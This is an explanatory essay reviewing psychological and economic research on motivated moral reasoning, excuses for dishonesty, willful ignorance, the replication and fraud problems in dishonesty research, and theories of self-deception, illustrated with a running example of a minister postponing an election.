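### Motive or sensitivity to context?

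People who rely on different principles in different cases are not necessarily rationalizing. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that no moral principle holds in every situation. A liberal might believe that sacrificing a Black man to save a mostly white orchestra is worse than the reverse because it repeats an old injustice. People can also switch principles without wanting a particular conclusion. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found that judgments depended partly on whether a dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences.

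Uhlmann and colleagues tested the first possibility by giving 38 students both trolley stories, half in each order. Students who believed that race mattered should have rated the two stories differently, but 24 of the 38 gave identical ratings, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.98. All the students wrote that race should not be a factor. Yet liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to sacrifice either man than liberals who read about Chip first. The first story apparently influenced which principle they chose, and they then applied that principle to the second.

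This suggests that the liberals in the earlier studies were not acting on a view about race that they would defend. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical ratings as separate observations. Some students may also have repeated their first answer to avoid seeming racist.

Showing people both cases is still a useful test, because someone who is responding to a morally relevant difference should be willing to defend it when the cases are side by side. The war study didn't include this step, and it changed the attackers along with the victims. A conservative could have said openly that the same number of civilian deaths is easier to justify when the attackers are fighting for a just cause. Many people would dispute whether the American cause was just, but the principle would explain the answers without inconsistency.

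### Adjusting the facts to fit the principle

People who have settled on a moral principle can still bend their beliefs about an act's consequences. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked more than 1,500 people how moral the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education were, regardless of their results, and then what costs and benefits each policy had. Someone could consistently think that the death penalty deters murder and is still wrong, but few people gave answers like this. The more immoral they thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected. In the footbridge dilemma, people who thought it wrong to push the man also rated him less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more.

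Such people might simply be good consequentialists who oppose the death penalty because they think it does not work. To rule this out, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either moral or immoral in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed people's factual beliefs as well as their moral views. People who read that the death penalty was immoral became more likely to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime.

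In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use the term factualization for this process of constructing factual-sounding justifications for a moral evaluation. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* attributes it to a wish for a world in which the right act also works best. If that is correct, people can distort facts without expecting to gain anything. The minister may want to stay in office, but a sincere belief that delay is right could by itself make her overestimate the damage and underestimate the drawbacks of waiting.

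The essay experiment shows that moral arguments can change factual beliefs, but it doesn't show why. A reader may reasonably suspect that a policy that seems wrong also does harm, since most wrong acts do. Liu and colleagues report the same correlation for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism and same-sex marriage. These surveys come from the same laboratory as the essay experiment, which no independent team seems to have repeated.

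*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence did not support. For instance, someone may think that loyalty obliges her to believe a friend is innocent of a crime. Believing out of loyalty may be a reasonable way to treat a friend, but moral considerations are a poor basis for factual estimates, such as how many polling stations will reopen.

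### Blaming the person one already dislikes

People also adjust their view of who caused a bad outcome. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants read about a young man who had a traffic accident while hurrying home. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Those who read about the cocaine thought he had played a larger part in causing the accident, although his reason for hurrying had no effect on how it happened. Alicke argues that people want to blame a person they disapprove of, so they judge his causal role and his control over events in ways that support the blame. Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2009), in *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, treat this adjustment as one of two general ways in which motives affect moral judgment, the other being the choice of principle.

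The same thing happens when people judge intentions. Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people are more likely to say someone caused a side effect intentionally if it is bad, such as damage to the environment, than if it is good. Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment and again found a very large difference. Alicke's accident story does not seem to have had a comparable large replication.

These judgments need not be motivated. In everyday speech, "he caused it" often means "he is to blame for it," so participants may have been answering a question about blame. Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of an intentional act and do not distort it.

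Cory Clark and colleagues reported in 2014 that students who thought a classmate had cheated on an exam believed more strongly in free will in general, as if to justify punishing the cheater. When Andrew Monroe and Dominic Ysidron later tried to reproduce this kind of result, they found that people attributed more free will to the wrongdoer, but their general belief in free will did not consistently change.

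### Imagining what might have been

Motivated reasoning about facts has a limit, because some facts are hard to deny. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, argue that people have more freedom with counterfactuals, or imagined alternatives to what happened. People can imagine a counterfactual without observing anything, and nobody can rerun history to check it. For example, if a minister cancels an election and says that turnout would have collapsed, nobody can find out whether it would have. There may also be more counterfactuals than facts that support any given conclusion, since events happened in one way but could have happened in countless others.

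Effron and colleagues identify several points at which people can steer their thinking about what might have happened, including what they imagine. When asked how the pandemic would have gone if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, Republicans tended to say much better and Democrats much worse. People also exaggerate the bad things they could have done but did not. Dieters who expected to eat fresh cookies remembered the foods they had earlier turned down as unhealthier than they were, which made the cookies seem more permissible.

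People can also choose whether to treat the imagined event as something that almost happened, which colors their view of what did happen, or as a contrast that makes reality look better or worse.

| | Treated as almost real | Treated as a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Better than what happened | Excuses: a false claim seems less dishonest because it could have been true | Condemns: a careless person could have taken more care |
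| Worse than what happened | Condemns: a boy who did not cheat would have done so without the hidden camera | Excuses: Saddam Hussein would have abused the Iraqi prisoners more than American soldiers did |

The hidden camera example comes from a study in which people saw a boy decline to cheat on a test. They judged him less moral than the average boy, but only if they thought he knew about the camera. The false claim example is similar to situations studied in research on cheating, where people are more willing to lie when they have a plausible excuse.

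Finally, people can decide how much an imagined event should count. Some Trump and Biden supporters agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened while Biden was president, but the Trump supporters blamed Biden more for the near miss. The other examples could reflect honest differences in belief, since a Republican who thinks Trump is competent should expect the pandemic to have gone better under him. Blame for the cyberattack is harder to explain this way because the two groups agreed on how close the attack had come, though they may still have disagreed about how much Biden had done to prevent it.

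Effron and colleagues draw largely on studies that Effron or Epstude ran with various collaborators, and they report no independent replications. They also accept that imagination is limited, since people tend to imagine alternatives that obey the laws of nature and undo recent events. Someone who wants to blame the other party for a weak economy will therefore usually think of that party's latest leaders. As a remedy, Effron and colleagues suggest deliberately imagining both better and worse alternatives and considering what each would imply.

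### Fixing the criteria first

If people choose standards to fit a conclusion, it should help to make them choose the standards before they know which conclusion they will support. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in 2005 by asking people to evaluate applicants for police chief. Each evaluator read about a man or a woman who was either streetwise or well educated. The evaluators thought the man and the woman equally streetwise or equally educated, but they gave more importance to whichever quality the man had and did not do the same for the woman. In another experiment, evaluators had to say how much each quality mattered before they learned the applicant's sex, and the bias against the woman disappeared.

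The study became influential outside psychology, and the University of California's *empirically based search practices* presents it to people who hire academic staff. But its main finding has not replicated. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated the first experiment with a much larger sample and preregistered analyses. Male evaluators slightly favored the woman (*d* = 0.13), and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 predicted that men would favor the man.

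Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective still shifted the criteria, but they gave more weight to the qualities the woman had, the reverse of the original result. Tierney and colleagues think many participants had learned to recognize this kind of study and did not want to look sexist. Attitudes to women at work may also have changed since 2005. So the replication counts strongly against the claim that evaluators adjust criteria to favor men, and less strongly against the claim that people adjust criteria to favor whichever candidate they prefer. The team did not repeat the experiment in which evaluators fixed their criteria first.

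Better evidence for setting criteria in advance comes from a study by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed. Participants read about two studies that compared home care with day care using different methods and reached opposite conclusions. They rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had to say which method was more valid before seeing the results.

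Ebersole's study also tested whether wishes or beliefs cause the bias by including people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. In a smaller 2011 study, such people had preferred whichever method favored day care, the answer they hoped for. In Ebersole's larger sample, they preferred the method that agreed with their beliefs. So fixing criteria in advance removed a bias that came from what people expected to be true. The study could not test whether this also removes a bias that comes from a strong wish, because wishes had no detectable effect in this sample.

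The method can work only if people do not know whom their criteria will favor. Evaluators who set their criteria before learning an applicant's sex could not tailor them to the man. The minister already knows she is behind in the polls, so if she writes down the conditions for a delay as the river rises, she can choose ones she expects the flood to meet. Legislators who wrote the conditions for a delay into an election law years earlier could not have known which party a flood would help.

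## Available excuses and dishonest behavior

In experiments that let people cheat without risk, many stay honest, and many of those who lie take less than they could. By contrast, a traveler who cared only about money would add €20, and probably more, to an expense claim that nobody would check. The usual explanation for people's restraint is that they also want to think of themselves as honest, so they weigh the gain from a lie against the damage to their self-image.

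An excuse reduces that damage. Suppose the traveler bought a client lunch on an earlier trip and lost the receipt. If she now claims for a lunch she never had, she can tell herself that she is only getting her own money back. This is a self-serving justification, a reason that lets her gain from a doubtful act and still feel honest. It doesn't have to mislead her about any fact. She knows that the claim is false, but the excuse makes it seem less bad to her.

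In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a theory they called self-concept maintenance. In a related theory by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people judge their own character by their actions, much as a stranger would. Regner (2016) explains in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* that an excuse then lets people attribute a selfish act to the situation rather than to their character.

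### How many people lie when nobody can check

In 2019, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, pooled 565 experiments with about 44,000 choices. The experiments used four tasks.

| Task | How a person can lie for money | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | Report a better number than the one rolled in private | 52% |
| Sender–receiver game | Send another player a false message about which option pays that player more | 51% |
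| Matrix task | Claim to have solved more number puzzles than one did | 48% |
| Coin flip | Report the winning side after a losing toss in private | 30% |

Researchers don't see the die or the coin, so they can estimate lying only for a whole group. About 17 percent of people should roll the lowest number. If only 8 percent report it, about half of those who rolled it must have reported something else. This estimate probably overstates lying in the group as a whole, because people who rolled the lowest number had the most to gain from lying.

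Most liars did not take everything they could. When each point on a six-sided die paid $1, people claimed $4.24 on average. They would have averaged $3.50 if everyone had been honest and $6 if everyone had lied as much as possible. In the matrix task, where a perfect score would look implausible, people claimed to have solved only 17 percent of the puzzles they had not solved.

When researchers randomly varied how much money they offered people, larger payments increased lying only in the sender–receiver game. This result fits less well with a simple trade-off between money and self-image, under which larger payments should increase lying in every task. Lying for more money may also damage a person's self-image more, which would cancel out the extra temptation, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test.

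The percentages in the table also depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), a post on the psychology blog Data Colada, points out that 48 of the 163 coin-flip results came from a single paper, in which people could lie to win a chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30 to 35 percent. The post also identifies errors in how Gerlach and colleagues coded some studies. After corrections, Gerlach and colleagues put the share of liars at 30 percent for coin flips and 50 percent for die rolls. It is safe to conclude that a large minority of people lie in these tasks and that many others do not, but the exact figures are a poor guide to how often people lie elsewhere.

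### Three rolls of a die, only one of which counts

In *Justified ethicality* (2011), Shaul Shalvi, Jason Dana, Michel Handgraaf and Carsten De Dreu tested whether a flimsy excuse makes people lie more. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but had to report the first roll.

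If everyone is honest, each number should make up a sixth of the reports. People who instead report the highest of their three rolls will produce a different pattern. The chance that all three rolls are *k* or lower is (*k*/6)³, so the chance that the highest is exactly *k* is

(*k*³ − (*k* − 1)³) / 216

| Number reported | Honest reports | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 3.2% |
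| 3 | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 42.1% |
| Average | 3.50 | 4.96 |

When people rolled three times, their reports resembled what would be expected if everyone reported their highest roll, while reports from people who rolled once resembled honest ones. Someone who rolled a 2 and then a 5 apparently felt able to report the 5, though reporting a 6 would have paid more and was no more likely to be caught. People also judged a lie as less unethical if the liar had seen the reported number on one of the extra rolls.

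The extra rolls let people report a number they had really seen, but gave no one a better claim to the money. Similarly, a minister with three forecasts of flood damage, only one of them official, might quote the worst and feel she was reporting a genuine forecast.

Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017), in *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, tested whether people must roll the extra numbers themselves to use them as an excuse. They had 181 students in Göttingen report their first die roll for a payment of €1 to €6. One group rolled the die twice more. The other two groups saw two extra results that another participant had rolled, either with the student's own die or with a different one. The three groups reported averages of 4.35, 4.23 and 4.43, with no reliable difference between them, so it seems to matter little who rolled the extra numbers.

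Bassarak and colleagues did not include a group that rolled only once, so their study cannot show that extra rolls increase lying. Their averages are also well below the 4.96 expected if everyone reported their best roll, and chance does not easily explain the gap. The students were probably a mixture of honest people, people who used the extra rolls and perhaps some who ignored the die altogether.

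The averages are close to the $4.24 that people claimed in Gerlach's pooled die-roll experiments, so the students did not lie much more than usual. This comparison is rough because some of the pooled experiments also let people roll more than once. The people who rolled once in the 2011 study were unusual in being almost entirely honest, which makes the difference between one roll and three look larger than it might in another sample. A large review by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond provides better evidence that extra rolls matter, finding that people lie more when experimenters tell them to test the die. Researchers have since adapted the die-roll task to people who let an AI agent report for them.

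### Choosing not to know

People can also give themselves an excuse by not finding out how their choices affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang demonstrated this in 2007. In their experiment, one participant chose between option A, which paid her $6 and another person $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When choosers could see all the payments, 74 percent chose B.

In another version, the chooser saw only her own payments. A coin toss had already determined whether the other person's payments were as above or reversed, with A paying the other person $5 and B paying $1. The chooser could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44 percent of choosers never did. Among those whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 37 percent made the fair choice.

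The excuse is better than it looks, because a chooser who doesn't know how the coin landed does no expected harm by taking the extra dollar. The other person would get $3 on average from either option. If the chooser did anything wrong, it was choosing not to know. Similarly, a minister could never ask how many people a six-month delay would leave without an elected council, and then honestly say that she knew of no serious harm.

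Dana and colleagues used the term moral wiggle room for situations that obscure the connection between a person's choice and its outcome. They created it in two other ways. In one, two people chose at the same time, and the recipient got the low payment only if both chose selfishly. In the other, a computer might make the choice if the person took too long, so the recipient could not tell who was responsible. In both, people were more selfish than when the connection was clear.

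*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reproduced the original result under stricter conditions. Some people may have avoided the button because clicking takes effort or delays payment, so this study had everyone open one of two folders, labeled to reveal or not reveal the other person's payments. The experimenters also could not tell who made which choice. The share of fair choices still fell from 78 to 22 percent, which suggests that people were not just trying to look good to the experimenters. However, only 27 people made these choices.

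Pooled studies show a smaller effect. In the meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 6,531 participants, 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People chose altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they were given it, less than half the drop that Dana and colleagues found. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 45 percent of people stayed ignorant across 14 studies that used this game, but the share ranged from 16 to 73 percent.

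Much of this variation comes from small design details. Zachary Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fewer still when they saw it unless they declined. Some people who never click to see it may not be paying attention. But Grossman and Hua report that people readily seek the information when ignorance is the default and would not excuse a selfish choice, which is hard to explain by inattention. They also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations to charity.

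It is less clear whether people want the excuse for themselves or for others. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue that the original theory left this open. They distinguish three reasons why wiggle room might make people more selfish: they expect less damage to their reputation, they think the social norm applies less, or they expect to feel less guilty. They also doubt that the version with two choosers belongs with the others. If the recipient gets the low payment, everyone knows that both people chose selfishly, so nothing is obscured. The choosers may instead feel less responsible because they share the blame.

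Excuses may also weaken people's sense of obligation to someone who has trusted them. Regner added a stage in which one participant could either settle for a small, safe payment to each of them or trust another to choose between the fair and the selfish option. In the ordinary version, 1 of 16 people chose selfishly, compared with 9 of 20 when they shared the decision with a second person. When participants switched roles and played again, the figures were 3 of 16 and 9 of 20. However, the groups were small, and an earlier trust experiment by Joël van der Weele and colleagues found no such effect, so it remains unclear whether excuses weaken this sense of obligation.

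### Risk as an excuse not to give

A donor may decline to give because the charity might waste the money. This could be an honest judgment about risk, since a gift that may achieve nothing is worth less than one certain to help, or it could be an excuse. Exley (2015), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, distinguished the two by checking whether the same people disliked the same risks when they had nothing to gain from doing so.

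In one study, participants valued lotteries that might pay money to themselves or to a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk very similarly when they compared a lottery for the charity with a certain payment to the charity, or a lottery for themselves with a certain payment to themselves. But when they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to risk in lotteries for the charity and less averse to it in lotteries for themselves. Both changes made it easier to justify favoring themselves over the charity.

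The design is persuasive because each person's answers in the choices without a conflict serve as a benchmark. A donor who was simply cautious would discount risky gifts with or without a conflict. Participants instead became more cautious when caution benefited them, as if they were looking for a reason not to give and used the risk as one. The minister who postpones an election might do the same by demanding near certainty that polling stations will be safe, while accepting much greater risks in a decision that suits her.

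### Excuses that pass from person to person

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the excuse, but outside the laboratory people usually hear excuses from one another. In 2018 the economists Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Jean Tirole proposed a model of how these excuses, which they call exculpatory narratives, circulate. Such narratives make a selfish act seem less harmful, a decent act more burdensome, or one person's contribution too small to matter. Other narratives make people feel more responsible.

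In a simplified version of the model, a person does the decent thing if

*v* × *e* + μ × (improvement in reputation) > *c*

Here *v* is how much she cares about others, *e* is how much good she thinks the act does, μ (mu) is how much she cares about her reputation, and *c* is the cost of the act. Her reputation is the best estimate of *v* that she or others can make from her actions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the people in a town care a lot about others (*v* = 8) and half do not care at all (*v* = 0). The cost of helping is 5 and μ is 0.5. At first everyone believes that helping does a fair amount of good (*e* = 0.6). The caring people help, because they get 4.8 from doing good and 4 from being recognized as caring, which together exceed the cost. The uncaring people would get at most 4 from a better reputation, so they do nothing, and everyone can see that they don't care.

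Now a story spreads that the aid never reaches the people it is meant for, and *e* falls to 0.1. A caring person would get only 0.8 from doing good and at most 4 from reputation, so she stops helping. Since no one helps any more, doing nothing no longer identifies anyone as uncaring, and the best estimate of *v* for each person is the average, 4.

The uncaring people benefit most from the story, though it hasn't changed what they do. Their reputation has risen from 0 to 4, but only because others have heard the excuse too, which gives the uncaring a reason to pass it on. People who care about others have a reason to keep it to themselves, because spreading it would discourage people from helping. In the full model, an excuse therefore spreads furthest where people who want it talk mainly to one another, and people who care about the outcome can stop it from spreading. The calculation is the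 same whether the aid is really going missing or someone made up the claim.

The model shows only that excuses could spread this way. The closest evidence comes from Thaler's experiment, in which people sent more false messages that suited the receiver's party when they wanted the receiver to find them truthful. There is also some evidence that excuses are easier to maintain in company. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* discusses experiments on individuals, but it also notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. In the meta-analysis *Collaborative Dishonesty*, which covers 10,923 participants, the behavior of people who repeatedly had a chance to lie together was correlated. They also lied more when no third party suffered, as one would expect if "nobody gets hurt" is a useful excuse. But partners may simply copy each other's lies without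 exchanging any reasons for them.

### Failed replications and false data

Some of the best-known research on dishonesty has failed to replicate. In Mazar, Amir and Ariely's 2008 paper, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a matrix task claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who recalled ten books from school (*d* = 0.48). The researchers concluded that a moral reminder makes it harder to cheat and still feel honest. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a preregistered replication by 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, with 4,674 participants, people who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

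A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect in larger studies. In 2021 Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data for one of the 2012 experiments, which concerned mileage reports to a car insurer. The reported distances were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, a pattern that real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

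In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four papers that Gino had co-written, including a different experiment in the signature paper. A Harvard Business School investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino has denied falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the Data Colada authors, and a judge dismissed her defamation claims in 2024.

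The problems extend beyond these cases. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in Gerlach's meta-analysis. He estimated that only about 38 percent of the significant results would be significant again in exact replications. About two thirds of the published tests were significant, but his model implied that only 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run were significant, so many failures probably went unpublished. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were too consistent to be plausible. Bartoš coded the tests alone, but his conclusions barely changed when he replaced a quarter of them with simulated results from sound studies. He notes that his estimates describe the literature as a whole, not any particular article, and cover only work published before 2019.

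There is no good evidence that reminding people of morality or moving a signature line makes them more honest. The idea that people lie less than they could does not depend on the discredited studies. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi developed the die-roll task independently, and many other teams have used it since. Work on willful ignorance began with Dana, Weber and Kuang, and dozens of experiments support it. Exley's work on risk is also independent of the discredited studies.

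The comparison between one die roll and three deserves more caution. It comes from a different team, but the groups had only about 60 people each, and it is the kind of research Bartoš found unreliable. Gerlach's figure for matrix tasks also needs care, since Mazar, Ariely and Gino produced much of the early work with that task. Gino and Ariely also claimed that creative people cheat more because they are better at inventing excuses, and this claim has some independent support. Bassarak and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more creative reported higher die rolls, but the correlation was only 0.21.

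### People who limit their own excuses

If excuses loosen people's standards, someone who wants to stay honest might try to avoid them. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia tested this in 2023, in experiments with more than 9,000 participants. As advisers, participants recommended one of two products to a client and earned a commission on one of them. Advisers who learn which product pays the commission before they see information about quality can interpret that information in the product's favor, which is harder if they judge quality first.

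Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked advisers whether they preferred to see their commission before or after assessing the product. About 30 percent preferred the order that limited their ability to distort their judgment, while more than 40 percent preferred the order that made distortion easier, even when this cost them money. Chance then determined whether advisers got the order they had asked for. Those who wanted to limit their bias did so only if they saw the commission after assessing the product.

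The result makes it harder to see self-serving judgment as a mistake that people would correct if they noticed it. Many of these advisers seem to have understood how the order would affect their judgment and chosen the one that favored their income. Others understood this too and protected their judgment, as the minister could by asking for the engineers' report before her staff tell her how a delay would affect the polls.

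Grossman and Hua describe studies in which some people chose not to look at the payments so that nothing could tempt them away from the generous option. This behavior is rare, and small changes in the wording or the payments often make it disappear.

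## How people come to believe their own excuses

A traveler who claims expenses for a lunch she never had still knows the claim is false, but other people come to believe their own excuses. A minister who first cites flood damage as a pretext for postponing an election may end up convinced that voting is impossible. Philosophers have long found it hard to explain how people can deceive themselves in this way.

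### One mind as deceiver and deceived

When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim does not. If self-deception works the same way, a minister who deceives herself into believing that a vote could not go ahead must also know that it could. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, calls this the static puzzle because it concerns her state of mind. The dynamic puzzle concerns how she got there. She would have to carry out a plan to mislead herself, and a plan she knew about should fail.

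*The Puzzle of Self-Deception* describes two general ways to explain how people can deceive themselves. Some philosophers divide the mind, so that one part can hold the truth and keep it from another. Donald Davidson, for example, thought that a person could hold two contradictory beliefs if a mental boundary kept her from putting them together. An old objection, which Jean-Paul Sartre raised against Freud, is that the part of the mind that hides the truth must know it in order to hide it, so the same puzzle arises again within that part.

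Mele instead denies that self-deception resembles deceiving someone else. On his account, a person deceives herself if her wishes bias how she treats the evidence and this bias leads her to a false belief that her evidence actually counts against. She need never have believed the truth or planned to deceive herself. The minister could form a false belief this way by reading a mayor's polite letter as a plea for delay, explaining away the engineers' report, dwelling on photographs of drowned villages, or telephoning only the worst-hit towns. Each is ordinary motivated reasoning, which experimenters have often observed.

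Critics usually object that Mele's account leaves out a peculiar feature of self-deceivers, who often behave as if they know the truth. A minister who sincerely thought the polling stations were unusable would happily visit one, but a self-deceived minister keeps finding reasons not to. Mele can reply that the self-deceived minister only suspects the truth, which is different from believing it. In 1979 Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for evidence of hidden knowledge by playing people recordings of voices. Some people failed to recognize their own voice even though their skin responded as it usually does to that voice. But other researchers later found the same mismatch with the voices of acquaintances, which people have little reason to deny hearing. It is also not clear that a bodily reaction is a belief.

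Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, call views like Mele's deflationary and defend a version of the divided mind. In their model, one mechanism chooses what a person says and does, and another draws conclusions about the person from those words and actions, as an onlooker would. People can therefore take their own behavior as new evidence about themselves.

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known experiment on self-deception. In it, 38 students held a forearm in very cold water before and after exercise, for as long as they could bear it, according to the Stanford University News Service. The researchers told one group that people with the healthier of two types of heart could tolerate more cold after exercise, and told another group that they could tolerate less. Tolerating the cold for longer cannot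 give anyone a better heart, yet most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they thought indicated a healthy one. Only nine of the 38 admitted trying to shift it. Two of those nine concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with about 60 percent of the others. Apparently, the change in tolerance reassured students only if they did not notice that they were causing it.

Hoping for a good result may have changed how much the students noticed the pain, without their ever knowing the truth and hiding it from themselves. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, found a similar effect in people tracking a dot on a screen. Participants who heard that speed was a sign of intelligence sped up, but only if the instructions were vague about how fast to go. With precise instructions, they could not have sped up without noticing.

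### Do sincere believers make better liars?

If people are disposed to deceive themselves, that is odd, because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves to deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011).

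Von Hippel and Trivers start from the risks of lying. A minister who says that the polling stations are unusable when she knows otherwise may sound nervous at a press conference, or stiff from trying not to sound nervous. Someone who believes what she says gives off no such cues. A liar also has to remember both the truth and the story and keep them separate, which takes mental effort and may slow her answers, while a sincere believer has only one version to remember. Finally, if journalists obtain the engineers' report, people will usually punish a minister who was honestly mistaken less than one who lied. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages.

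One explanation for how a person can deceive herself is that her mental processes are partly separate. People can have memories and attitudes that they are not conscious of, and automatic reactions that differ from their deliberate ones. A person may therefore retain the truth in one of these forms while consciously believing her excuse. She may also never learn the truth, if she stops looking while the evidence still suits her.

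Von Hippel and Trivers's theory depends on people being good at spotting lies, and experiments suggest that they are not. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies in which people judged whether someone was lying, and found that they were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If people can barely tell lies from truth, a costly way of hiding lies would have had little advantage in natural selection. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory lies are unrepresentative, because strangers tell them about trivial matters and nobody can question the liar or check the story later. That is a fair point about small communities, but it does not show that nervousness gives liars away. People who know each other may catch lies mainly by comparing stories and checking facts, and believing one's own lie does not protect against that.

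Steven Pinker raised a different objection in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011). He accepts that self-deception could help someone fool a suspicious audience, but he doubts that people need false beliefs to motivate themselves. A person who is too timid would do better to act on a lower chance of success than to overestimate her chances, because she could be bold and still know the odds. In his own comment on the theory, Mercier proposed that these biases are by-products of other things, such as the one-sided search for reasons that his argumentative theory describes. He also pointed out that false beliefs can damage a speaker's credibility when others discover them.

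### Believing something in order to persuade others

The theory predicts that people become more biased when they expect to persuade someone, and that this bias makes them more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested both predictions in one laboratory experiment with 688 people. Everyone took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before any conversation, the researchers measured how likely each person privately thought they were to have one of the two best scores in their group.

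Schwardmann and van der Weele measured participants' confidence with a bet. Participants named the probability *P* at which they would be equally happy to win a prize with probability *P* or to win it if they really were among the top two. Someone who privately thinks her chance of being in the top two is 50 percent but says 70 will sometimes give up a 60 percent chance of the prize for one she thinks is 50 percent, so exaggerating lowers her expected winnings. People who expected to persuade others still gave probabilities about 6 percentage points higher than people who didn't know about this opportunity.

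To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers gave participants feedback on their scores that was partly random. As a result, some people became more confident than others who had done equally well, and they were more persuasive in the conversations. This is good evidence for both claims. But most people like to think they are clever anyway, so the experiment does not show whether people can come to believe something whose only appeal is its usefulness in an argument.

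Competitive debating comes closer to that, because debaters do not choose their side. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Organizers announced a motion, such as regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them about a fact that would help one side, for instance whether more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

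After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought the facts were about 7 percentage points more likely to favor the motion if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. They also became about 6 points more confident that their side would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. The side they argued for made little difference at first to how they divided money between charities, but a small gap appeared after the debate.

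| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that one's side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

An hour of listening to good opponents did not bring the two sides' beliefs back into line, even though debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. At the two online tournaments, where the researchers asked again on the second day, about 80 percent of the gap in factual beliefs remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Debaters with above-average experience shifted about half as much in their factual beliefs but just as much in their confidence. The judges, who were experienced debaters, predicted the bias fairly well, so knowing about it does not seem to prevent it.

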